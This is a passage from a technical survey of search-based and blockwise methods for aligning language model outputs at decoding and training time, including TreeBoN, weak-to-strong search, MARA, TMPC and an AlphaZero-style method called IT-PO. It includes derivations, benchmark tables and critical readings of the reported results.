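Treating each block of tokens as a single step gives the same soft value at the end of each block as the token-level equations. When the only reward comes at the end of the response, $e^{V^*(s)/\beta}$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over complete continuations, and grouping their tokens into blocks does not change that average. In the two-token example, treating each response as one block gives a starting value of ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25, as before. Using blocks therefore does not change the optimal policy if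 the search can consider every possible block.

No search can do that for long blocks, because the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length. For a 200-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens:

| Tokens per block | Decisions | Possible actions at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $10^{5}$ |
| 20 | 10 | $10^{100}$ |
| 200 | 1 | $10^{1000}$ |

A search that makes fewer decisions can accumulate less loss from errors in its value estimates. Suppose the search always takes the candidate with the highest estimated value, and no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Each decision can then lose up to $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best candidate. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total loss is at most 4 over 200 decisions and at most 0.2 over ten.

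This calculation assumes that the best action is among the candidates. If only one block in twenty is good enough to lead to a good response, ten samples will include no such block 60% of the time. Longer blocks therefore reduce accumulated scoring errors but make it harder to sample a good candidate.

### What each step costs

The next table compares three ways to generate a 200-token response with ten candidates per step. The last column counts the response tokens the scorer processes if it starts from the beginning of the response for every score.

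| Method | Scores | Generated tokens | Tokens read by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 2,000 | 200 | 201,000 |
| Ten blocks of 20 tokens | 100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A token-level search generates little text because one run of the language model gives the probabilities of all ten candidates. For longer blocks, the model has to generate each candidate in full. If the scorer can store its results for earlier text, it processes about 2,000 new tokens in all three cases, and the difference in scoring computation mostly disappears.

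Block search therefore generates about as much text as best-of-N. Unlike best-of-N, it can drop a poor beginning and use the remaining samples to continue a better one, as the blockwise variant of Controlled Decoding does.

### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, guide a large model with two small ones: a model after preference training, $\pi^*$, and the same model before it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They score a prefix $y'$ by

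$$\log \pi^*(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

This score is the prefix's implicit reward divided by $\beta$. If the small trained model is optimal, the score ranks unfinished responses by their soft values without a separate value function.

The search has three settings: the number of partial responses to keep ($W$), the number of continuations to sample from each ($K$), and the length of each continuation in tokens ($L$). With $W = 2$, $K = 2$ and $L = 30$, each step works as follows:

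1. The large model writes two 30-token continuations of each of the two partial responses.
2. The small models score the four results.
3. The search keeps the best two and repeats.

With $W = 1$ and an unlimited $L$, the method is best-of-N. With $L = 1$ and every possible next token as a candidate, it is ordinary beam search over tokens.

Because the large model proposes every continuation, the text tends to stay close to what that model would write, even without an explicit KL penalty. But the score is the small models' soft value, which assumes that their optimal policy will finish the response. The large model may finish it differently, so the score is only an approximation.

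Steps longer than a token also let weak-to-strong search work across models with different tokenizers. The search turns each continuation into ordinary text, which the small models split into their own tokens. It can even guide a model available only through an interface that returns text. Emulated fine-tuning, by contrast, needs a shared vocabulary because it adjusts each next-token probability.

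Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2 with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and its version before DPO. The trained Zephyr model scored 13.2% by itself. These are the length-corrected win rates of the models it guided:

| Large model | Ordinary sampling | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
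| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Best-of-N used the same score and the same number of parallel samples, 16 for the two smallest models and four for the others. It produced more than half of the improvement in four of the five rows, so searching in steps added less there than the score did. With Tulu 2 as the guiding pair, searching in steps beat best-of-N by a larger margin, between 1.2 and 3.5 points.

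The gain over best-of-N was smallest for GPT-3.5 with both guiding pairs. Zhou and colleagues used 100-token steps for that model because the interface does not store earlier computations, so every step reprocesses the whole text. With longer steps, the search has fewer chances to drop a poor beginning.

The best step length depends on the task. When Zhou and colleagues used a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to guide larger models, short steps worked best for writing positive film reviews, where a single word can make the text more positive. An intermediate length worked best for summaries, whose quality depends on longer stretches of text. The search also did best on reviews when it kept one partial response and sampled 16 continuations, and on summaries when it kept eight and sampled two continuations of each.

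They also tried beam search on the large models' own probabilities, which Rafailov and colleagues had found helpful for a summarisation model trained with DPO. It did not consistently improve scores on AlpacaEval 2, and the score for Llama 3 8B fell from 22.9% to 21.9%.

### TreeBoN: when can a search drop a response?

Block search works only if the score of an unfinished response helps predict the score of the finished one. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this for an ordinary reward model in *TreeBoN*. They sampled responses of up to 192 tokens to one prompt and found barely any correlation between the score of the first third of each response and its final score. Ending the prefixes where the language model was uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at natural breaks, helped only slightly.

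The scores also jumped from sentence to sentence. In an answer about estimating variance, the score fell by 6.1 with the sentence that introduced the formula and rose by 4.1 with the line that began to explain its symbols. A search that stopped just after the formula could have dropped a good answer.

Qiu and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, as a search has to. This may be why they found a weaker correlation than *Adaptive Blockwise Search* found across prompts, although the reward models also differed. Evidence from a single prompt is weak by itself.

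TreeBoN therefore uses implicit rewards from a DPO model for unfinished responses and an ordinary reward model only for the final choice. In the standard setting with a limit of 192 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Sample 128 openings of 48 tokens each.
2. Keep the 32 with the highest implicit reward.
3. Sample four 48-token continuations of each, which gives 128 partial responses again.
4. Repeat the selection and extension until the responses reach 192 tokens, then return the one that the ordinary reward model scores highest.

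This generates 24,576 tokens, exactly as many as best-of-128. Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, on 100 general instructions in three runs. The table gives win rates against best-of-128 with the ordinary reward model, each with a standard error of about 3 points:

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with the ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
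| Best-of-128 with the implicit reward | 61.6% | 56.0% | 56.3% | 54.9% |
| TreeBoN | 63.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

The tree barely helped with the ordinary reward model, which fits the weak correlation. At 192 tokens, best-of-128 with the implicit reward did nearly as well as TreeBoN, so most of that gain comes from the implicit reward. The tree seems to help more at 384 tokens. With a different DPO model, TreeBoN's win rate fell from 63.6% at 192 tokens to 51.3% at 768, so the advantage for long responses is not reliable.

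TreeBoN also weights each token's log ratio by one over its position. In a 48-token opening, the first four tokens carry almost half of the total weight. The theory supports the plain sum, because the intermediate soft values cancel only when all tokens have the same weight. The two had similar win rates, at 62.1% and 61.5%. Subtracting the reference policy's log probability mattered far more, since ranking by the DPO model's log probability alone gave a win rate of 22%.

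Qiu and colleagues report that TreeBoN with eight openings beat best-of-128 with a win rate of 54.5%, using 6.3% of the computation. That win rate is about one and a half standard errors above 50%, so it is safer to say that TreeBoN roughly matched best-of-128 with far less computation.

On grade-school mathematics, with a scorer that judges each reasoning step, TreeBoN solved 51.0% of problems within 192 tokens, compared with 43.7% for best-of-128. With a limit of 384 tokens, both methods solved more than 95%. The tree search helped when many solutions reached the token limit before finishing, perhaps because it favoured openings that made faster progress.

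### Spending more samples on the opening

Weak-to-strong search and TreeBoN draw the same number of samples at every step, while *Adaptive Blockwise Search* draws most of its samples at the beginning. For responses of up to 128 tokens, its standard schedule samples 64 candidates for the first 32-token block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the next three. After each block it keeps only the best candidate. This totals 120 blocks, or 3,840 tokens, the same as best-of-30. For mathematics, the blocks have 64 tokens, because a 32-token block often cut a reasoning step in two.

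GPT-4.1 compared the results with ordinary samples from the same model. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with the decreasing and increasing schedules each averaged over three variants:

| Task | Best-of-30 | Increasing | Equal | Decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 68.7% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Answers to harmful questions | 75.4% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 89.4% |
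| Positive film reviews | 82.4% | 85.1% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 62.7% | 65.0% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain over best-of-30 comes from searching in blocks. Moving samples from later blocks to the opening adds about 2 points, which is within the uncertainty for 300 prompts, although the methods rank in the same order on all four tasks. For film reviews, two of the eight models did better with equal numbers of samples in each block.

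The mathematics figures do not measure accuracy. The judge was instructed to prefer longer and more detailed answers when both were correct, so a win can come partly from style.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* justifies taking more samples at the beginning by noting that candidates differ most there. On 50 dialogue prompts, the variance of the reward scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. This alone would hardly justify such a steep schedule, because extra samples bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 samples lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 only 2.34. Raising the first block from 30 samples to 64 therefore gains 0.3 standard deviations, which is about as much as the search loses by cutting the fourth block from 30 samples to 8, even though scores vary half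 as much there. A better reason to favour the opening is that it constrains the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that starts by refusing a harmful request is likely to stay harmless.

The first few words are often enough to tell whether an answer is safe or a review is positive, but they are a weaker guide to the quality of a long explanation. This difference may also explain why block search worked here with an ordinary reward model, while TreeBoN's block search did not.

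### Where a block should end

Blocks of a fixed number of tokens can split a sentence. CARDS, an earlier method, instead ends a block where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token. It then uses rejection sampling, which is more likely to keep blocks with higher scores and draws a new block whenever it discards one.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, object that a model can be confident and wrong. Such a model may write a long false passage before CARDS checks it. Uneven blocks also waste hardware when a server handles many requests together, because every request must wait for the longest block before the reward model can run. STARS uses fixed blocks of 15 or 30 tokens, so all the requests pause together. (The "synchronous" in its full title refers to this, and its steps are still longer than a token.)

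With 64 requests at a time, ordinary sampling produced 210 tokens per second, STARS with 15-token blocks produced 185, and CARDS produced 120.5. Each rejection discarded 15 tokens in STARS and an average of 45 in CARDS. However, CARDS gave better text. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, its responses won or tied against ordinary samples in 64.5% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for STARS. With Mistral, the figures were 69.8% and 64.5%. STARS therefore appears to trade some quality for speed, although Quamar and colleagues describe its quality as competitive.

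### Training with blocks

*MA-RLHF* also trains with blocks of tokens, called macro actions, though the language model still writes one token at a time. A macro action can start after any text, so only the termination condition determines where one ends and the next begins. One version ends a macro action after a fixed number of tokens, and another ends it at the boundary of a grammatical unit such as a phrase or clause. The fixed length worked best in the experiments and became the default.

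Grouping tokens into blocks shortens the distance between an action and its reward. If PPO treats every five tokens as one action, a reward 100 tokens away is 20 steps away. With the advantage estimation that RTO used, the reward then keeps 36% of its direct influence on the estimate for that action instead of 0.6%, and the estimate depends less on the value network.

Credit assignment is coarser with blocks than with single tokens, because every token in a block gets the same advantage. A block's importance ratio is the product of its token ratios, so it also moves away from 1 faster than a single token's ratio. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the ratio is about 1.05 for a five-token block and about 1.22 for a 20-token block, which is outside PPO's usual clipping range.

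A developer can give one reward per segment and still treat each token as an action. To learn these rewards, the developer can add up a model's scores for the segments of a response and use the total in the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons of complete responses then determine only the totals, as they do for token rewards, but a 200-token response with 20-token segments has ten rewards to determine instead of 200.

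Zhou and colleagues tried segment rewards in a small experiment on positive film reviews. They used PPO to train two larger models with the log ratios of their GPT-2 pair as the reward. One version gave the accumulated reward every five tokens, and another gave all of it at the end. More frequent rewards sped up training and raised both the training reward and a separate measure of sentiment. RTO's results on general instructions followed the same pattern.

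### MARA: several decisions per token

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Accept or Reject*, divide the choice of a token into smaller decisions. Their method, MARA, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to accept or reject its suggestions:

1. The language model lists its most probable next tokens, from most to least likely.
2. The network looks at the first candidate and accepts or rejects it.
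3. If it accepts, the token joins the response and the process moves to the next position. If it rejects, it looks at the next candidate for the same position.
4. If it has rejected every candidate but the last, it must accept that one.

The state consists of the prompt, the response so far and the current candidate, and the only two actions are to accept or reject the candidate. A rejection changes the state by replacing the candidate, but leaves the response so far unchanged.

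The probability of choosing the $k$th candidate is the probability of accepting it times the probabilities of rejecting all the earlier ones. Suppose there are three candidates, and the network accepts the first with probability 0.5 and, after rejecting the first, accepts the second with probability 0.6. The three candidates then have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With suitable acceptance probabilities, the network can produce any distribution over the listed candidates, so the two-action process can represent every token-level policy that stays within the list.

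A network that accepts or rejects candidate tokens one at a time makes somewhat more decisions than the response has tokens. In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, the network accepted the first candidate 66–74% of the time, depending on the length of the candidate list, and one of the first three more than 95% of the time. If it accepts the first candidate at 70% of positions, the second at 20% and the third at 10%, a 200-token response takes 280 decisions.

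The network has three layers and about 4 million parameters when used with an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its input is the language model's internal state after processing the candidate, so each rejected candidate requires an additional run of the language model. Training uses the usual RLHF reward and the soft actor-critic algorithm, which can reuse old samples and, unlike PPO, does not require all machines to wait for one another.

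Zhang and colleagues measure success by the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. A result of +20% with no ties means winning 60% of comparisons. These are averages over seven Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Opponent | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without MARA | +26.3% | +25.9% | +33.6% |
| PPO-style RLHF | +20.8% | +16.2% | +18.9% |
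| DPO | +9.4% | +15.2% | +13.2% |
| Aligner | +5.6% | +4.4% | −1.8% |

Aligner is a separate 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites finished answers. MARA performs about as well and is faster, at 31 tokens per second compared with Aligner's 21.

All three datasets focus on safety, and a loss of helpfulness may not show in the overall figure. With Mistral 7B v0.3 on SafeRLHF, MARA improved harmlessness by 51% but lowered helpfulness by 17%, even though the training reward gave helpfulness twice the weight of harmlessness.

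A network trained with one language model can guide another, but the benefit varies. A network trained with Llama 3.1 8B improved Llama 3 8B by 27% on SafeRLHF. One trained with Mistral 7B v0.3 improved Llama 3.1 8B by only 1.5%, compared with 40% for a network trained with Llama 3.1 8B itself.

### Textual model predictive control: revising a draft

Iterative refinement rewrites the whole response at each step, so it can repair an early mistake, which a search that only adds text cannot do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* that token-level guidance suffers from a "curse of horizon", because it is hard to tell which of the hundreds of decisions before the outcome were good. Rewriting whole responses, they say, suffers from a "curse of dimensionality", because each step has to find an improvement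 among an enormous number of possible texts.

Their compromise borrows from model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan, and then plans again. The text version, TMPC, works as follows:

1. The language model writes several complete responses.
2. A reward function scores the segments of each response.
3. Segments above a threshold go into a small buffer. When the buffer is full, better segments replace worse ones.
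4. The model writes new complete responses with the segments in the buffer as guidance, and the process repeats.

Wang and colleagues call the stored segments subgoals. The search identifies them after scoring them, so it does not need to fix their boundaries in advance. In translation, a subgoal is a sentence matched to its source; in a long answer, it is a group of related sentences; and in a program, it is a milestone, such as passing one more test.

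They tested TMPC with Llama 3.1 8B on literary translation from Chinese. The scores come from an automatic measure of translation quality, on which higher is better:

| Method | To English | To Russian | To German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| ARGS (token steps) | 64.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO (rewrites whole responses) | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
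| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |

TMPC did best among the methods without training in two of the three languages. Into English, it matched GPT-4o, which scored 94.6.

The poor results for ARGS fit the argument about long horizons but don't prove it. ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished translations may be wrong. A fair test of whether horizon length matters would use equally accurate scores for token steps and longer steps.

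Best-of-60 has no long horizon because it chooses among complete translations by reward, yet its German translations scored lower on the quality measure than ordinary output. This suggests that the reward model and the quality measure disagree on some texts. TMPC may do better partly because a sentence next to its source is easier to score than a long passage.

For long answers to dialogue prompts, TMPC generated one initial response and then three more in each of three rounds, ten in total. GPT-4 judged its answers better than those from best-of-20 and from a DPO-trained model. When Wang and colleagues varied the buffer and segment sizes, the average reward changed by less than 0.1. It dropped sharply when new segments replaced the oldest ones instead of the worst, so the method depends on keeping the best segments. Translation into English improved for three rounds and then declined slightly,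 so more rounds do not always help.

On 500 short programming problems, TMPC passed all the tests for 61%, compared with 48% for TPO after four rounds. It also beat best-of-35. The tests served as both the reward during the search and the measure of success, so the result applies when a developer has tests available while the model writes the program.

Revision also changes the decision process. The state now includes a draft and a buffer, and different sequences of revisions can produce the same text. The probability of a final response is then a sum over all the sequences that produce it. This sum is hard to compute, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is hard to measure. Rafailov and colleagues' proof that each token-level reward has its own Q-function also no longer applies directly, because it assumes that a text only grows. Search that backtracks therefore needs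 separate guarantees, which a later section covers.

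## Learning a tree-search policy from preferences

Block searches such as TreeBoN score each candidate once, then keep it or drop it. A tree search returns to the same prefix many times, looks further ahead and revises its earlier estimates. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, became superhuman by training a neural network to imitate such a search and then searching again with the improved network. *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) proposes IT-PO, a method that uses preference pairs to train a language model to choose as a tree search would, without running the search. The terms step-synchronous and step-asynchronous come from this paper, which has one version of the method for tokens and one for sentences.

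### AlphaZero-like search for text

In a search tree for text, each node is a prefix and each branch is an action that extends it. For every branch, the search stores a visit count $n(s,a)$ and a value estimate $Q(s,a)$. It builds the tree through repeated simulations, each with four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the current prefix, the search follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it reaches a prefix without branches.
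2. Expansion: it adds several possible continuations of that prefix to the tree.
3. Evaluation: a value function estimates the final reward from there. Alternatively, the model finishes the response and a checker or reward model scores it.
4. Backup: the search passes the result back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each value estimate.

The selection score is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

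where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, $N$ is the total number of visits to the branches at $s$, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have led to good results. The second favours actions that the model considers likely but the search has rarely tried. After a set number of simulations, the search chooses an action at the current prefix according to the visit counts, appends it to the text and starts again from there.

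Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, built such a search with a learned value function. Each action was a sentence in reasoning tasks and a token in preference alignment, where responses have no obvious steps. The token trees were 64 levels deep, with up to 50 branches per node. The sentence trees for grade-school mathematics had only eight levels, but each node had at most six sampled sentences, so the best next sentence might not be among them.

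Token-level tree search worked well even with an unreliable value function. With a small GPT-2 model, greedy decoding earned an average reward of 0.32. Picking each token by its estimated value lowered this to −1.30, but the tree search, MCTS-α, raised it to 2.22. Best-of-N reached 1.52 with about three times as many runs of the model. Tree search had no such advantage on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. MCTS-α solved 51.9% of the problems, while a reward-weighted vote among independently sampled solutions solved 52.3% with slightly fewer tokens.

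Feng and colleagues also trained the model on the search's outputs. After one round, its accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Searching with the new model and retrained value and reward networks reached 56.5%.

### What the visit counts approximate

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain what AlphaZero's visit counts compute. For a prefix with $|A|$ candidate actions, they define the visit distribution, with one extra visit per action to avoid division by zero:

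$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1+n(a)}{|A|+N}$$

The selection score then becomes $Q(a) + \lambda_N\, \pi_\theta(a)/\hat\pi(a)$, with $\lambda_N = c\sqrt{N}/(|A|+N)$. They show that the visit distribution follows the solution of a regularised problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\; \sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, y)$$

This resembles the RLHF objective, but the two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped. The coefficient $\lambda_N$ also changes during the search. Once $N$ exceeds the number of actions, it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the search relies increasingly on its value estimates.

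Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation of the solution. The derivative of the objective with respect to $y(a)$ is $Q(a) + \lambda_N \pi_\theta(a)/y(a)$, which is the selection score with $y$ in place of $\hat\pi$. At the optimum, moving probability from one action to another brings no gain, so every action must have the same score. Calling that score $\alpha$ gives

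$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

No simple formula gives $\alpha$, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval until the probabilities sum to one.

The search raises the visit count of the action with the highest selection score. Grill and colleagues prove that this action's share of visits is never above its probability under $\bar\pi$, so each visit corrects a shortfall. If $\bar\pi$ stays fixed during the search, they obtain the bound

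$$\max_a \big|\bar\pi(a) - \hat\pi(a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{|A|-1}{|A|+N}$$

In the two-token example, suppose the search is given the best reward reachable from each first token, which is 1.10 for A and 1.95 for B. With $c = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, it visits B in seven of the first eight simulations. The visit distribution then gives B a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.86 in the exact solution. After 100 simulations, these probabilities are 0.941 and 0.945.

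Such close agreement takes many more simulations when there are many candidates. The table gives the bound for two of the tree widths that Feng and colleagues used and for a full vocabulary:

| Candidate actions | 5 simulations | 50 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sentences | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50 tokens | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless for a full vocabulary. Even the smaller figures assume a fixed target, but in a real search the value estimates and $\lambda_N$ keep changing.

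When simulations are scarce, Grill and colleagues recommend using $\bar\pi$ instead of the visit counts. It responds at once to a newly found good branch, and it can improve the probability of actions the search has never tried. They tested this with MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment. On the video game Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, $\bar\pi$ did much better at five simulations per move and slightly better at 50.

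### Removing the unknown term

IT-PO uses two language models. The preference model $\pi_\theta$ comes from DPO. The search model $\pi_\phi$ learns to approximate $\bar\pi$, with $\pi_\theta$ as the starting policy. Putting $\pi_\phi$ in place of $\bar\pi$ and rearranging the formula gives

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s) - \lambda\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\phi(a \mid s)}$$

The term $\alpha(s)$ is unknown and differs from prefix to prefix. Chen and colleagues remove it by comparing the token $a_t$ in the training data with an alternative $\hat a_t$ that the search model samples from the same prefix. Write $g_t(a)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)/\pi_\phi(a \mid s_t)$. Both tokens share the same $\alpha(s_t)$, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

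$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_t,\hat a_t) = \lambda\,\big[g_t(\hat a_t) - g_t(a_t)\big]$$

For a numerical check, let $\pi_\theta$ be the optimal policy in the two-token example, with $\beta = \lambda = 1$, and use the implicit rewards of the first token as Q-values. The search policy then starts with B 64% of the time, up from 57% under $\pi_\theta$. The ratio $g$ is 1.18 for A and 0.90 for B. Before rounding, these ratios differ by 0.29, as do the implicit rewards of the two tokens.

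Chen and colleagues next turn Q-values into rewards by taking the reward of a token to be its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They rely on Rafailov and colleagues' result that this reward can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences. The soft value of every prefix is then zero, because $\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_\theta = 1$. A token's soft Q-value therefore equals its implicit reward.

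Adding the reward of each alternative to the difference between the two tokens gives a total for the whole response:

$$\mu(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat a_t \mid s_t)} + \lambda\,\big[g_t(\hat a_t) - g_t(a_t)\big]\right)$$

The search model then minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\mu(y_w) - \mu(y_l)\big)$ over the preference pairs. This form of the loss is reconstructed from the proofs in the paper's appendix, and its gradient matches the one Chen and colleagues analyse. The loss contains no value function, and the search model never has to compute $\alpha$.

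For a preferred response, the gradient raises the probability of each token in the data and lowers that of the sampled alternative. For a rejected response, it does the opposite. The ratio $g$ scales each update. If $\pi_\theta$ gives a token probability 0.4 and $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.2, $g$ is 2, and it falls to 0.5 if $\pi_\phi$ raises that probability to 0.8. Chen and colleagues expect this to produce focused text after good openings and more varied text after bad ones.

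### The sentence version and the training loop

In the step-asynchronous version, each action is a sentence $b$ of $\ell$ tokens. The search model samples an alternative sentence from the same prefix, and the ratio becomes a product:

$$g(b) = \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} \frac{\pi_\theta(b_i \mid s, b_{<i})}{\pi_\phi(b_i \mid s, b_{<i})}$$

The unknown $\alpha(s)$ cancels as before. The product can become very large or very small, like the importance ratio of a long response. Chen and colleagues compute the ratios as exponentials of differences between log probabilities to keep the gradients from exploding or vanishing. This avoids some rounding problems but doesn't change the ratio.

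Both versions alternate between the two models:

1. Train the preference model on the labelled pairs with a form of DPO that allows for some wrong labels.
2. Train the search model with the IT-PO loss.
3. Have the search model write several responses to each prompt, and rank pairs of them by the difference in $\mu$.
4. Add the pairs with the largest differences to the dataset, retrain the preference model and repeat.

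The simpler method, ITS-α, generates text by sampling tokens or sentences from the search model. ITS-Rollout first adapts the search model to the test prompts by generating eight responses to each, ranking them with the preference model and training it on the ranked responses. This adaptation took Chen and colleagues an extra half hour to an hour.

### Results on dialogue

Chen and colleagues tested the token version in the same setting as TDPO, with Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The table gives accuracy against the preferred test responses and the entropy of 25 sampled ones:

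| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| RTO | 61.43% | 3.314 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33% | 4.915 |
| IT-PO, preference model | 67.75% | 4.564 |
| IT-PO, search model | 69.12% | 5.315 |

The search model had the highest accuracy and diversity. Its lead over TDPO₂, which adds a per-prefix penalty to DPO, is only 1.8 points, and the paper gives no margin of error. The experiment also used Pythia, a small, old model. An earlier section reported that TDPO did no better than DPO on newer models, so an advantage on Pythia may not carry over to them.

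Much of the gain seems to come from repeated training. After one round, GPT-4 rated the preference model about as highly as DPO and the search model about as highly as RTO, both well below TDPO. The two models overtook TDPO only after five rounds of training on their own ranked responses. DPO with five rounds of self-generated pairs would have been a fairer baseline, because it would separate the effect of the IT-PO loss from that of the extra data.

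### Results on reasoning

The sentence version used Llama 2 7B for GSM8K and for Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. These are the results when each method returns one answer, with the average number of generated tokens:

| Method | GSM8K | Game24 | Tokens on GSM8K | Tokens on Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 41.4% | 12.7% | 98 | 76 |
| Highest value at each step | 52.5% | 64.8% | 485 | 369 |
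| MCTS-α | 51.9% | 63.3% | 561 | 412 |
| ITS-α | 53.2% | 67.6% | 561 | 380 |
| MCTS-Rollout | 47.8% | 71.3% | 3,400 | 670 |
| ITS-Rollout | 51.6% | 73.2% | 3,800 | 646 |

MCTS-Rollout restarts every simulation from the original prompt instead of committing to one step at a time. The best IT-PO result leads the best baseline by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.9 points on Game24. Both leads could be due to chance, because the standard error of a single score is roughly 1.4 points on GSM8K, with about 1,300 test problems, and 2.6 points on Game24, with about 300.

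The baseline figures are identical to those Feng and colleagues published for a model that had not yet learned from its own searches, whereas IT-PO had five rounds of such learning. After one round, MCTS-α scored 56.5% on GSM8K, above IT-PO's 53.2%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that IT-PO outperforms an explicit search with a learned value function, although IT-PO gets similar results without one.

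ITS-α's advantage over MCTS-α on Game24 was larger for narrow trees. With six branches per node, ITS-α scored 46.1% and MCTS-α 41.6%. With 50 branches, the scores were 75.0% and 74.5%. This makes sense if the search model proposes better sentences, because a wide tree is likely to contain a good one anyway.

Chen and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 36.1% with greedy decoding, 36.7% with MCTS-Rollout and 40.2% with ITS-Rollout. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the search model gave 38.2%, even though that model scored only 20.5% by itself. A small search model can therefore help a larger preference model. But some of the gain may come from fine-tuning alone, because the greedy baseline is the original model with three worked examples in its prompt, and the paper doesn't report a greedy score after fine-tuning.

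The sentence version also did better on two other tests. On ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, ITS-Rollout scored 75.3% and MCTS-Rollout 69.2%. On chess endgames, ITS-Rollout won 99.8% of the time and MCTS-Rollout 98.8%.

These scores are all far below the state of the art. In experiments by Samineni and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved more than 91% of GSM8K. These lower scores are useful only for comparing methods on the same model.

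The reasoning data also differed from ordinary preference data. Chen and colleagues paired the correct solution to each question with a solution to a different question, chosen because the reference policy assigned it high probability. A model can often distinguish the two by topic, without checking any calculations. Any ability to detect a wrong step must therefore come from the model's earlier training, from imitating correct solutions, or from the later rounds of self-generated pairs.

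### Whether the theorem covers IT-PO

Grill and colleagues' formula accepts any Q-values, so it doesn't guarantee that they are good. In AlphaZero, they come from the search and improve as it looks further ahead. Frankston and Howard show why this matters with an example in which going left earns 1 and going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. If the player makes the second choice at random, going right is worth −0.5, so left looks better. A search with about 1,000 simulations estimates that going right is worth 1.98 and goes right 98% of the time.

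The Q-function of an ideal DPO model also looks ahead, but the KL penalty limits the benefit. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, going right has a soft value of 1.31, which beats the 1 on the left. With $\beta = 2$, going right has a soft value of only 0.77, so the model prefers left. An AlphaZero-like search with enough simulations would go right in both cases, because its penalty shrinks as simulations increase.

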